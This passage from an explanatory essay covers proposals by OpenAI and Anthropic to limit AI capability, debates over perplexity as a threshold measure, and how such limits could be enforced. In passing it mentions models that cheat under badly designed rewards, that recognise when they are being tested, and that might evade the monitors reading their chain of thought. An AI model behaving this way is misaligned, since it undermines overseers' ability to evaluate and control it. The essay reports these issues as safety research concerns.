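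Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that safe AI is possible. Altman had made a similar argument in 2015, but about Google rather than China. Amodei also defended founding Anthropic much as OpenAI's founders had defended OpenAI. He argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top", for example when job candidates tell a rival that they turned it down over a safety practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

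### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI's leaders had meanwhile begun to treat human control as something that set the company apart. At an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, Altman said there "should not be a handoff to AI", according to The National. On 30 November he and Brockman published a statement proposing common standards for superintelligence.

The first principle is that there should be limits on how intelligent a superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI reasoned that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. In its 2022 plan, the company had treated alignment as the problem to solve, but Altman and Brockman now held that solving it might not be enough.

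The second principle is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than let people lose control of what happens to them, and they wanted every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

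### Perplexity as a speed limit

Thresholds require a measure, and Pachocki (2026) had proposed one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, the geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

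The logarithm of perplexity is the loss in OpenAI's scaling laws. In the example it is ln 4, or 1.39. OpenAI published its models' loss on text and code kept out of their training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI saw at each level. The second column assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
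| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects important new abilities |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He thought that AI might set off an "avalanche" of basic advances in training as soon as 2027, and that safety research was unlikely to keep up.

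As a basis for limits, perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power. It falls when developers find better methods as well as when they buy more chips, so a laboratory cannot avoid the limit by becoming more efficient. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for limits, and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

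But nobody knows where a limit should go. As Yudkowsky pointed out, no one predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores. Perplexity also doesn't measure how intelligent an AI is "relative to people", which OpenAI's first principle requires. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. By this measure AI passed people years ago, when it could do very little of their work.

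### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on scaling laws in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then make the model far more capable without changing its loss.

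IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, noting, according to Mint's *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

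Kaplan also worried that limiting only pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, its models with more pretraining were slightly better aligned, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautioned that these scores are becoming harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. He would combine several measures, including tests of a model's abilities after all its training, direct tests of whether it can evade its monitors, and outside auditors working inside each company.

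Developers could also manipulate the score by changing how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,200 longer ones. If each has a total loss of 1,040, the first has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 0.87. That difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but laboratories also test on different texts. Microsoft's AI chief objected that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

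Given these objections, perplexity is a poor choice as the only limit, but it is reasonable to use it as one of several. OpenAI proposed using it "alongside other evaluations". The charts are probably most useful for tracking one company's progress over time, which does not require the numbers from different laboratories to match.

### Whether the limits could bind anyone

The proposal is not yet binding. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to Mint, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. The promise never to build superintelligence at the cost of human control includes no test, so a company could sincerely make it, decide that its monitoring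 was good enough and carry on. OpenAI's earlier promise to stop competing with a careful rival at least included a rough trigger.

Anthropic's delay has a similar weakness. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date or could confirm the new one. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. This is some evidence that the delay is real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to continue.

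Companies that agree on limits among themselves also risk lawsuits like the one four consumers brought in September over the pacing proposals. A law would remove much of that risk and cover companies that refuse to limit themselves voluntarily. Amodei's plan for such a law had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who responded to Amodei's essay by writing that laws are better than blog posts, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently.

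OpenAI could commit to a limit without waiting for Congress or its rivals. Since the 2025 reorganisation, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation has been able to stop the release of a system. OpenAI could publish a first limit, let outside evaluators measure its models against it, and give the committee the power to halt training when a model reaches the limit. OpenAI might lose its lead if other laboratories ignored the limit, which is why the company wants shared standards. But outsiders could then check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise of 30 November. Altman and Brockman do not mention such a step in their statement.
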